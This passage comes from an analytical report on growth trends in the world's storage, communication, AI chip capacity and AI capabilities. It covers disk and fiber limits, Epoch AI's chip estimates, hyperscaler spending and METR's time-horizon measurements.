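However, Pinto and colleagues left out AI and cryptocurrencies. They cite estimates of AI's electricity use as low as 7 to 10 terawatt-hours a year worldwide and as high as 40 in the United States alone, compared with their total of 415 for 2021. AI's share of computing is probably larger than its share of electricity, because AI chips perform more operations per unit of energy than ordinary processors. If AI chips were growing much faster than the devices in the study, growth in the world's total computing capacity could have been speeding up again by 2022 even if growth in ordinary computing was not.

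## Have storage and communication sped up as well?

The growth rate of two-way communication rose between 1986 and 2007 but has fallen since. The growth rate of digital storage did not rise in those years, and it has also fallen since. Total storage can still appear to accelerate because the total includes analog media, such as video cassettes, that digital devices have replaced.

### The inventory's results

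Hilbert and López measured storage as installed capacity but communication as actual traffic. They expressed both in optimally compressed bytes, the size the content would have with the best compression methods available, so a film doesn't count as more information just because it is in an older, bulkier format. They found that storage grew from 2.6 exabytes (billion billion bytes) in 1986 to 309 in 2007, or about 25 percent a year. Two-way telecommunication, by telephone and internet, grew 28 percent a year, and broadcasting grew 7 percent.

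Hilbert gives the yearly growth for each seven-year interval. The storage figures for 2007 to 2014 follow from *Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017), which estimates the world's storage at 4.6 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes) in 2014. That estimate is rougher than the others and draws partly on figures from IDC, a market research firm.

| Period | All storage | Digital storage | Two-way telecommunication | Digital telecommunication | Broadcasting |
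|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 29% | 59% | 8% | 29% | 7.5% |
| 1993–2000 | 19% | 59% | 25% | 31% | 7.0% |
| 2000–2007 | 28% | 55% | 56% | 56% | 7.3% |
| 2007–2014 | 47% | 48% | – | – | – |

After 1993, the growth rate of total storage rose by roughly half from each interval to the next, much as a double exponential requires, even though the growth of digital storage was slowing over the same years.

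The mix of media explains the difference. In 1986 less than 1 percent of stored information was digital. Vinyl records held 14 percent and audio cassettes 12 percent, according to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes*. The digital share reached 25 percent in 2000 and 94 percent in 2007. These shares imply that analog storage grew about 29 percent a year until 1993 and 15 percent a year until 2000, then shrank by about half by 2007 as people gave up video cassettes. Growth in total storage slowed with analog growth in the 1990s, then caught up with digital growth. The shift from analog to digital can no longer speed up the total, since less than 0.5 percent of storage was analog by 2014.

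Digital storage grew at a nearly constant rate before 2007, but this combined two opposite trends. Growth in the number of digital storage devices slowed from 26 percent a year in the first interval to 7 percent in the last, while growth in the average device's hardware capacity rose from 19 to 33 percent a year.

Telecommunication is the strongest case for acceleration. Its continuously compounded growth rate tripled from the first interval to the second and doubled from the second to the third. But as with computing, a changing mix of slow- and fast-growing traffic could produce the rise. If 0.6 percent of the traffic in 1986 had grown by 63 percent a year throughout and the rest by 6 percent, the totals for all four years would be within about 2 percent of the inventory's. A formula with two growth rates and two starting sizes can often match four data points, so the close fit is weak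 evidence that traffic actually grew this way. Still, the totals alone cannot establish second-order growth.

Broadcasting grew at a roughly constant rate. Television accounted for more than 90 percent of all information transmitted, so telecommunication's acceleration barely shows in the combined total, which grew by between 7 and 8 percent a year in every interval.

### Kryder's law

Hard disks accounted for much of the improvement in storage devices. Kryder's law is the expectation that the number of bits a disk stores per unit of area will keep growing exponentially. It is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

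Disk density has grown in bursts. It rose by about 60 percent a year for much of the 1990s and roughly doubled every year around 2000, after manufacturers introduced more sensitive read heads. Growth then slowed. In 2009 Kryder projected that if density kept rising by 40 percent a year, a small drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes by 2020 and cost about $40. Seagate now makes a 40-terabyte drive, but it fits only 4 terabytes on each disk, according to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*. That is a fifth of the 20 terabytes per disk that Kryder projected for 2020. Cloud companies were still testing the drive in late 2026.

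Prices followed a similar course. For about thirty years, the cost of a byte on disk fell by 30 to 40 percent a year, so a dollar bought 43 to 67 percent more storage each year. By 2016 it was falling by only about 20 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 25 percent more. Lauhoff and Decad (2024), who work on storage at IBM, found that disk progress had slowed while flash memory and tape kept improving at their historical rates.

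Lauhoff and Decad also found that manufacturers shipped about 11 times as much disk, flash and tape capacity in 2023 as in 2008, a growth rate of only 17 percent a year. Installed capacity can grow faster than shipments for a time, but its growth rate eventually approaches theirs, so the 48 percent growth of 2007 to 2014 could not have lasted.

### AI and the storage shortage

Demand from AI data centers has since raised shipments again. Seagate shipped 695 exabytes of high-capacity "nearline" disks in fiscal 2026, up 40 percent from 497 the year before, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*. MarketBeat reports that Seagate's finance chief expects growth in the mid-20 percent range over the next two to three years.

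Prices have risen as well. Western Digital, the other leading disk maker, shipped 22 percent more capacity in its latest quarter than a year earlier and charged 28 percent more per terabyte, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call*. Together, these increases account for its 55 percent rise in revenue. At the higher price, a dollar bought about 22 percent less disk capacity. Western Digital is investing in denser disks and automation but does not plan to make more drives.

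Flash prices have risen even faster. The price of the storage systems that large organizations buy rose from about $0.29 to $0.39 per gigabyte in one quarter of 2026, mainly because of flash and other memory chips, according to IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026). IDC expects spending on these systems to rise by 23 percent in 2026 but the capacity shipped in them to fall. It expects no meaningful relief from the memory shortage before the end of 2027.

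Storage technology is still improving, even though prices have risen. The parts Seagate makes itself keep getting cheaper per terabyte as its disks become denser. But buyers now get less storage for their money, and shipments are growing more slowly than digital storage did before 2007. The recent pickup is a recovery from a slow period, with no sign yet of a new, higher growth rate.

### Data created and data stored

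IDC's estimates of the world's data are much larger. They cover the "global datasphere", the data that people and machines generate in a year. IDC projects that this will quadruple between 2024 and 2030, to 718 zettabytes, an average growth of 26 percent a year.

Most of this data never needs permanent storage. Security cameras, for example, may overwrite their footage within days. Seagate has more than 40 percent of the disk market, so its shipments suggest that all manufacturers ship at most about 2 zettabytes of capacity a year. By comparison, the datasphere was about 180 zettabytes in 2024. Asianet Newsable reports that disks should hold about 60 percent of the data generated in 2030. That would be 430 zettabytes, more than 200 times what the industry now ships in a year, so the 60 percent makes more sense as a share of the data that people keep.

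The datasphere is therefore a poor measure of storage capacity. A projection to 2030 also can't show whether the growth rate is rising, because the forecasters chose that rate.

### Doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In a later mailing-list message, Odlyzko links the best-known version of the claim, a doubling every 100 days, to the telecommunications company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year.

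Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated the actual traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links of the internet.

| Period | Traffic in the final month | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 16 terabytes | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 1994–1996 | 1,500 terabytes | 10-fold | 4 months |
| 1996–2000 | 20,000–35,000 terabytes | 1.9- to 2.2-fold | 11–13 months |

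So the claim was roughly true for two years, when the internet first reached the general public. But if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month, about 10,000 times the real figure. Each of the 150 million American users would have had to receive about 5 megabits per second around the clock. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, pointed out that most still had 28-kilobit modems, which are nearly 200 times slower.

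CAIDA blames the error on a lack of data. The government-funded NSFNet backbone had published precise traffic figures, but it closed in 1995, and commercial providers would not release theirs. Coffman and Odlyzko think the evidence was always plentiful and that hardly anyone bothered to check it.

In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States to 90 megabits per second. JANET's own statistics show that traffic from the United States grew by less than a third over the following days, so weekday use fell from nearly 60 percent of capacity to about 35 percent. A press release had reported that afternoon use quickly climbed above 80 megabits per second, which seemed to confirm that traffic would fill any capacity that companies built.

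The belief in extreme growth encouraged heavy investment in optical fiber. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to investors discovering that the capacity built or under construction greatly exceeded demand. Capacity is therefore a risky measure of growth during an investment boom, because it partly reflects how much investors expect people to use.

Extrapolating from a short burst of growth can be very misleading. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60 percent a year from 1965 to 1970, and at that rate the country would have had 200 billion of them by 2000.

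### Internet growth since 2008

Coffman and Odlyzko thought internet traffic might keep doubling every year until about 2010, but growth slowed well below that pace. The research firm TeleGeography tracks international internet bandwidth, the capacity of the links that carry internet traffic between countries. The table combines its figures from Cablefax's *bad news good news for global internet capacity*, a TeleGeography press release, and two reports by its analyst Paul Brodsky, *international internet bandwidth* (2025) and *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026).

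| Year | Bandwidth (terabits per second) | Growth in that year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | 68% | 1.3 years |
| 2012 | 77 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2021 | 786 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 2025 | 1,835 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2026 | 2,259 | 23% | 3.3 years |

Bandwidth growth has trended downward, apart from a surge to 34 percent in 2020 during the pandemic. Growth in average international traffic has also slowed, from 39 percent in 2011 and 35 percent in 2012 to 24 percent a year between 2022 and 2026.

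These figures leave out private networks, which carry much of the traffic of large content and cloud companies and are expanding faster than the public internet. These companies also store copies of popular material close to users, so a film need not cross a border each time someone watches it. But growth in global bandwidth demand, a broader measure, has also slowed, from 45 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2024, according to TeleGeography's *Sample our Transport Networks insight*.

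Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, see more continuity. They point out that the network equipment maker Cisco projected that internet traffic would grow 26 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, close to the inventory's 28 percent for telecommunication. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the 28 percent is an average of rates that rose from 8 to 56 percent.

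AI could speed up traffic growth again. Brodsky cites the company AppLogic's finding that AI traffic grew 90 percent on fixed networks in 2025, though it remained negligible compared with video and social media. If AI made up 1 percent of traffic and kept growing at that rate while everything else grew 24 percent a year, it would take about 11 years to reach half of the total. Overall growth would rise only slowly at first.

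### The limits of optical fiber

The capacity of the best available communication links has grown at a rising rate over several centuries. *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues, 2016) traces this capacity over 500 years. It typically grew by less than 10 percent a year in the era of flags and semaphores, by around 20 percent after the electric telegraph arrived, and by about 40 percent in the two decades before 2016. The growth rate surged between 1987 and 1995, as optical fiber spread to undersea cables, and hit a low around 2001.

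Ellis and colleagues matched this history with a simple rule in which capacity grows 5.75 percent a year for every billion people alive. The rule resembles Kurzweil's model, with population in place of the resources devoted to computing. But they could not establish that population causes the growth, and they thought the growth rate was leveling off at about 40 percent.

Physics also limits how much a single fiber can carry. The standard formula for its capacity, C, is:

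C = 2B · log₂(1 + SNR)

B is the range of usable light frequencies, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and the 2 is there because light has two polarizations, which can carry separate signals. Conventional amplifiers cover about 5 terahertz. With a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the formula gives about 100 terabits per second. Doubling that rate would require a signal a million times stronger than the noise.

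Engineers cannot get there just by using brighter light. Intense light changes how the glass itself bends light, which makes signals at different frequencies interfere with one another. This distortion grows with the cube of the signal power, P. If N is the noise from the amplifiers and η measures how strongly the fiber distorts the signal, then approximately:

SNR = P / (N + ηP³)

The ratio peaks when the distortion equals half the amplifier noise. Beyond that point, more power reduces capacity. Signal processing can remove some of the distortion, but Ellis and colleagues saw little room for large gains per channel without major innovations.

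Network operators can instead run many fibers side by side, much as chipmakers added cores when clock speeds stopped rising. This lets total capacity keep growing, but copying existing equipment does not by itself reduce the cost or energy per bit. Ellis and colleagues therefore expect further progress to depend on sharing amplifiers and combining components across fibers. Without such savings, capacity could grow only as fast as operators' spending and energy use.

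## Is the build-out of AI chips a new acceleration?

The world's AI chip capacity is growing faster than its total computing capacity did in earlier decades, but the growth rate has fallen since peaking around 2023. Pinto and colleagues found that growth in the world's total capacity slowed after 2013, but they did not count AI chips.

### From revenue to chips

Most companies do not disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from what buyers pay. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

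Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and their price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei's chips and is least confident about Amazon's.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. An error as large as the 15 percent shortfall for Blackwell would change the annual growth rate measured over three years only slightly, from 3.3-fold to about 3.5-fold.

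Epoch AI then converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100s, and its B300, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5.

This unit is easy to understand, but it measures only peak speed. Nvidia's H200 counts the same as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The totals also count chips sold, including some that are not yet running and any that have worn out.

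### The surge of 2023

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that seem to conflict.

| Period | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Installed capacity of Nvidia chips | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| 2022–2025 | Capacity sold per quarter | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2023 | Capacity sold per quarter | about 6-fold | 5 months |
| 2024–2026 | Capacity sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

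The first figure comes from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia alone. Epoch AI published the second in January 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The last two come from an October 2026 analysis, in which Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100.

The first two rows show growth speeding up, and the last two show it slowing down. Nvidia's quarterly sales, as estimated in the January data, show both changes more clearly.

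| Quarter | Capacity Nvidia sold (H100-equivalents) | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 | 3.0-fold |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6-fold |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold |
| Q1 2024 | 571,000 | 6.2-fold |
| Q2 2024 | 682,000 | 3.2-fold |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4-fold |

Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only 8 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, before the surge. A trend line that starts in 2022 therefore averages a nearly flat year, a year of extraordinary growth and a period of more typical growth. Growth since 2024 has been only slightly faster than the average growth in Nvidia's installed capacity from 2019, which was 2.3-fold a year.

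The 3.3-fold figure may also be somewhat too high, because the data include makers other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024. Those makers supplied about 25 percent of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share earlier, the growth rate was closer to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI expects their earlier absence to have little effect, since they accounted for less than 10 percent of total production up to that point, but the trend line uses quarterly sales.

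Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to reported sales by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

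### New capacity and total capacity

Most of these rates describe new capacity, the chips sold in each quarter. Total capacity is the sum of all those sales and can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, and that the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. These figures imply that the total grew nearly fourfold in 2024.

The next table sets total capacity at the end of 2024 to 10 and assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

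| Year | Added during the year | Total at year-end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.4 | 10 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 20 | 30 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 50 | 80 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 125 | 205 | 2.6-fold |

As with storage, the total can outgrow sales only for a time, so second-order growth would require sales to speed up again.

### The largest data centers

The biggest sites have grown faster than AI chip capacity as a whole. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that period, and is planned to reach 1.1 million in July 2026 at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. An earlier Epoch AI study of leading AI supercomputers found a doubling time of nine months, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

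This speed-up may not last. Cottier expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In Epoch AI's list of planned sites, the largest would have 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. The size of the largest site would then double about every ten months from Colossus 2 onward. Companies could still announce other sites, since the largest ones take less than two years to build, but construction could also be delayed.

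The record for a single site partly reflects how companies distribute their chips. If they put more of them in one place, the record rises faster even if the world total does not grow any faster.

### Capacity for running agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step, depend heavily on memory. As an agent writes, its chips repeatedly read the model and the agent's earlier work from memory, and they often exchange data with other chips. A chip's peak speed is therefore a poor guide to how many agents it can run.

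In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips in measuring how well hardware runs trained models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

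This may be the best evidence that the usual figures understate recent growth. But it covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the growth rate is rising. The difference could also be a one-time gain from a chip generation with better memory and faster links. Over a longer period, the memory bandwidth of Google's TPUs grew more slowly than their peak speed.

### What share of the world's computing do AI chips hold?

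Growth of 2.5-fold a year is an annual increase of 150 percent. The world's computing grew by at most 95 percent a year in Hilbert and López's inventory, and by about 90 percent a year before 2013 in Pinto and colleagues' longer series. AI chips have grown faster than either rate, but new technologies often grow very quickly at first, as internet traffic did in the mid-1990s.

Whether AI chips have changed the growth of the world's information processing depends on their share of the total, which no inventory measures. By January 2026, AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so together these chips could perform about 3 × 10^22 per second.

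Extending Hilbert and López's 2007 totals at the growth rates from the longer series (about 90 percent a year until 2013 and 22 percent after that) gives a rough figure for all other computing. By the end of 2025, general-purpose computers would have reached about 3 × 10^21 instructions per second. Including the graphics chips and other specialized chips in ordinary devices would bring the total to about 10^23.

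AI chips would then account for about 90 percent of the total if it includes only AI chips and general-purpose computers, but about 23 percent if it includes the other chips too. These shares treat an 8-bit operation as equal to an ordinary instruction. If four 8-bit operations equal one instruction, the shares fall to about 70 and 7 percent. AI chips have therefore probably overtaken the world's ordinary processors, but perhaps not its graphics chips.

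The next table shows how fast the world total would have grown for different AI shares, assuming all other computing grew 25 percent a year and AI chip capacity grew 3-fold in 2025 and 2.7-fold in 2026.

| AI chips' share at the end of 2025 | Growth of the world total in 2025 | Growth of the world total in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 25% | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 90% | 163% | 156% |

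In every row, AI chips have raised the total's growth above the recent 22 to 28 percent. For growth in 2025 to exceed the 95 percent rate of 2000 to 2007, AI chips would have had to make up more than about 60 percent of the total at the end of 2025. So the total's growth has very likely sped up since 2022, but it is unclear whether it is faster than ever before.

In the first three rows, the total grows faster in 2026 even though the growth of AI chips slows, because the total combines a fast-growing part with a slow-growing one.

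### Spending, prices and speed

The capacity that buyers get depends on three things:

capacity bought = spending ÷ average price per chip × average speed per chip

Epoch AI's January data allow a rough split for Nvidia over two years that include the surge. The dollar amounts are approximate because the data use a single price for each chip model.

| | Q3 2022 | Q3 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
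| Spending | $2.7 billion | $23.1 billion | 8.4-fold |
| Average price per chip | $12,400 | $21,700 | 1.8-fold |
| Average speed (H100-equivalents) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.3-fold |
| Capacity bought | 74,000 | 832,000 | 11.3-fold |

The average chip became 2.3 times as fast, but its price rose almost as much, so a dollar bought only a third more computing. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly 90 percent of the growth.

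Blackwell chips then made technical progress more important. If performance per dollar has kept growing at its recent 49 percent a year, spending must grow by about 68 percent a year for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. Spending then contributes a little more than half of the growth in capacity.

In Kurzweil's model, so much extra spending should also have raised the growth rate of price-performance. But the 49 percent is no higher than the average since 2016, so most of the extra growth has come from buying more chips.

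### Cash flow

Hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centers, have paid for most of the build-out from their own profits. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23 percent. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

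In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion they took in from operations, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. They have reduced share buybacks by 83 percent, so they can save little more there.

Spending has not slowed yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the industry expects spending of about $1.3 trillion in 2027. It also cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that cash flow at six large companies will stay negative through 2027 and recover by 2029.

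The companies can have negative cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for a data center up front and deduct its cost from profits over many years. All five were still profitable in Epoch AI's analysis. They can also borrow or sell shares, but growth then depends on investors' willingness to fund it, as it did during the fiber boom of the late 1990s.

### Electricity and chip manufacturing

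Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. This includes cooling, networking and other equipment, which together need more power than the chips.

Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its power capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Computing per watt therefore improved by roughly a third each year.

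*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky still thinks the United States can probably supply enough electricity, because energy costs little compared with chips and companies can install gas turbines quickly. One company brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Ostrovsky also writes that American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. That figure implies a marked slowdown. If the United States had half of the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 100 by the end of 2030 by growing only 46 percent a year.

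Chip factories are a more immediate constraint. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in 2025: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and high-bandwidth memory. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint. Manufacturers can add capacity, but until they do, shortages raise prices and each dollar buys less computing.

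### A projection to 2030

Suppose new AI chip capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, power demand doubles every year, and chips keep the same share of the four companies' spending. The table starts from 15 million H100-equivalents and the companies' planned spending for 2026. American output starts at $30 trillion and grows 2.5 percent a year after inflation.

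| Year | AI chips at year-end (million H100-equivalents) | Power at full load (gigawatts) | Four companies' spending (trillion dollars) | Spending relative to US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 30 | – | – |
| 2026 | 40 | 60 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2027 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 2028 | 260 | 240 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2029 | 650 | 480 | 3.4 | 11% |
| 2030 | 1,600 | 960 | 5.8 | 17% |

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related investment within the United States was only about 0.8 percent of output in early 2026. The table's figures are higher because they include spending abroad and spending on things other than AI.

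By 2030, though, four companies would be spending the equivalent of 17 percent of American output. Even if the hyperscalers' operating cash flow kept growing at its recent 29 percent a year, it would cover only about a third of that. The chips could draw 960 gigawatts at full load, or about 30 percent of the world's average electricity consumption in 2024. Brookings reports that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours that year, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, which implies average world consumption of about 3,200 gigawatts.

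The recent growth rate could plausibly last another year or two, but maintaining it until 2030 would probably require AI to raise economic output a great deal. Second-order growth would be even harder to sustain, because spending would have to grow by a larger percentage each year unless chips began to improve faster.

Slower growth in spending would be easier to finance. If spending grew only as fast as the hyperscalers' cash flow, at 29 percent a year, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, new capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the rate at which the world's total computing capacity grew between 2000 and 2007.

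## Are AI capabilities improving at a rising rate?

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, by the two measures researchers use most. Since then both measures have grown at a roughly constant rate, which looks more like a one-time increase in the growth rate than second-order growth. Internal data from one developer, Anthropic, suggest a further speed-up since late 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

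METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a minute and usually fail at tasks that take them many days. METR therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon that METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR then plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line.

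The human times are uncertain, because METR averages only the successful attempts and has to guess when nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

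ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

### From seven months to less than four

| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | METR | 196 days, or about 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| 2024–2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
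| Up to November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last row comes from METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two points alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, though they come from different sets of tasks.

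The growth rate is therefore about 80 percent above the long-run average, but most of that rise had happened by 2025. If the rate had kept rising at the same pace, the doubling time should have fallen below three months by now. The 3.5-month figure rested on few data points, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a continuing rise.

A change of tasks does not explain the speed-up. Lifland and Jurkovic found the faster rate with METR's old set of tasks, before METR introduced a larger set in January 2026. METR (2026) also combined its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested, and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

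The newest horizon estimates are very imprecise, since few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At the recent growth rate, horizons would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. Lee warns that an apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Opus 4.6 was still within the existing trend's predicted range.

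### Other kinds of task

The growth rate also depends on the kind of task. AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming, mathematics and most of METR's tasks.

METR's November report added tasks that need more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show the level of ability but not how fast it is improving.

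*Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research work rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. If METR's S-curve applies to these tasks, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. This rough calculation from four numbers suggests slower growth than on METR's tests.

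The success rate also fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so the length of task that the agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses that stricter threshold and finds that OpenAI's progress is falling further behind extrapolations of METR's chart.

Growth is slower still when models have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the horizon under this restriction has doubled about once a year since 2019. GPT-5.5, a leading model of April 2026, had a horizon of three minutes. Much of the faster growth on METR's tasks therefore seems to come from models' ability to work through a problem step by step.

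### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI tests into one score. No single test lasts long enough to show a trend over many years, because new models soon get nearly everything right. But many models have taken several tests, so Epoch AI can link an old, easy test to a newer, harder one through the models that took both. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a sensitivity a for each test, using much the same formula as METR:

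expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In its first study of the trend, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also placed a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, after which growth was 40 percent faster, compared with 90 percent for the ECI. It looked for a single break in each case, and acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

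A later analysis attributes the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model.

### One step or a continuing rise?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most direct comparison of exponential and superexponential curves for AI capabilities. It fits eight curves to the ECI, to the logarithm of METR's horizons, and to indexes built from mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizons means that the horizons themselves grow double exponentially.

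Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

Nagy and colleagues similarly found that, for older technologies, a curve with one break scored slightly better than curves that bend smoothly. Epoch AI's result is also uncertain, because several superexponential curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI checked whether its rankings held when it left out some of the data, but it did not calculate formal confidence intervals.

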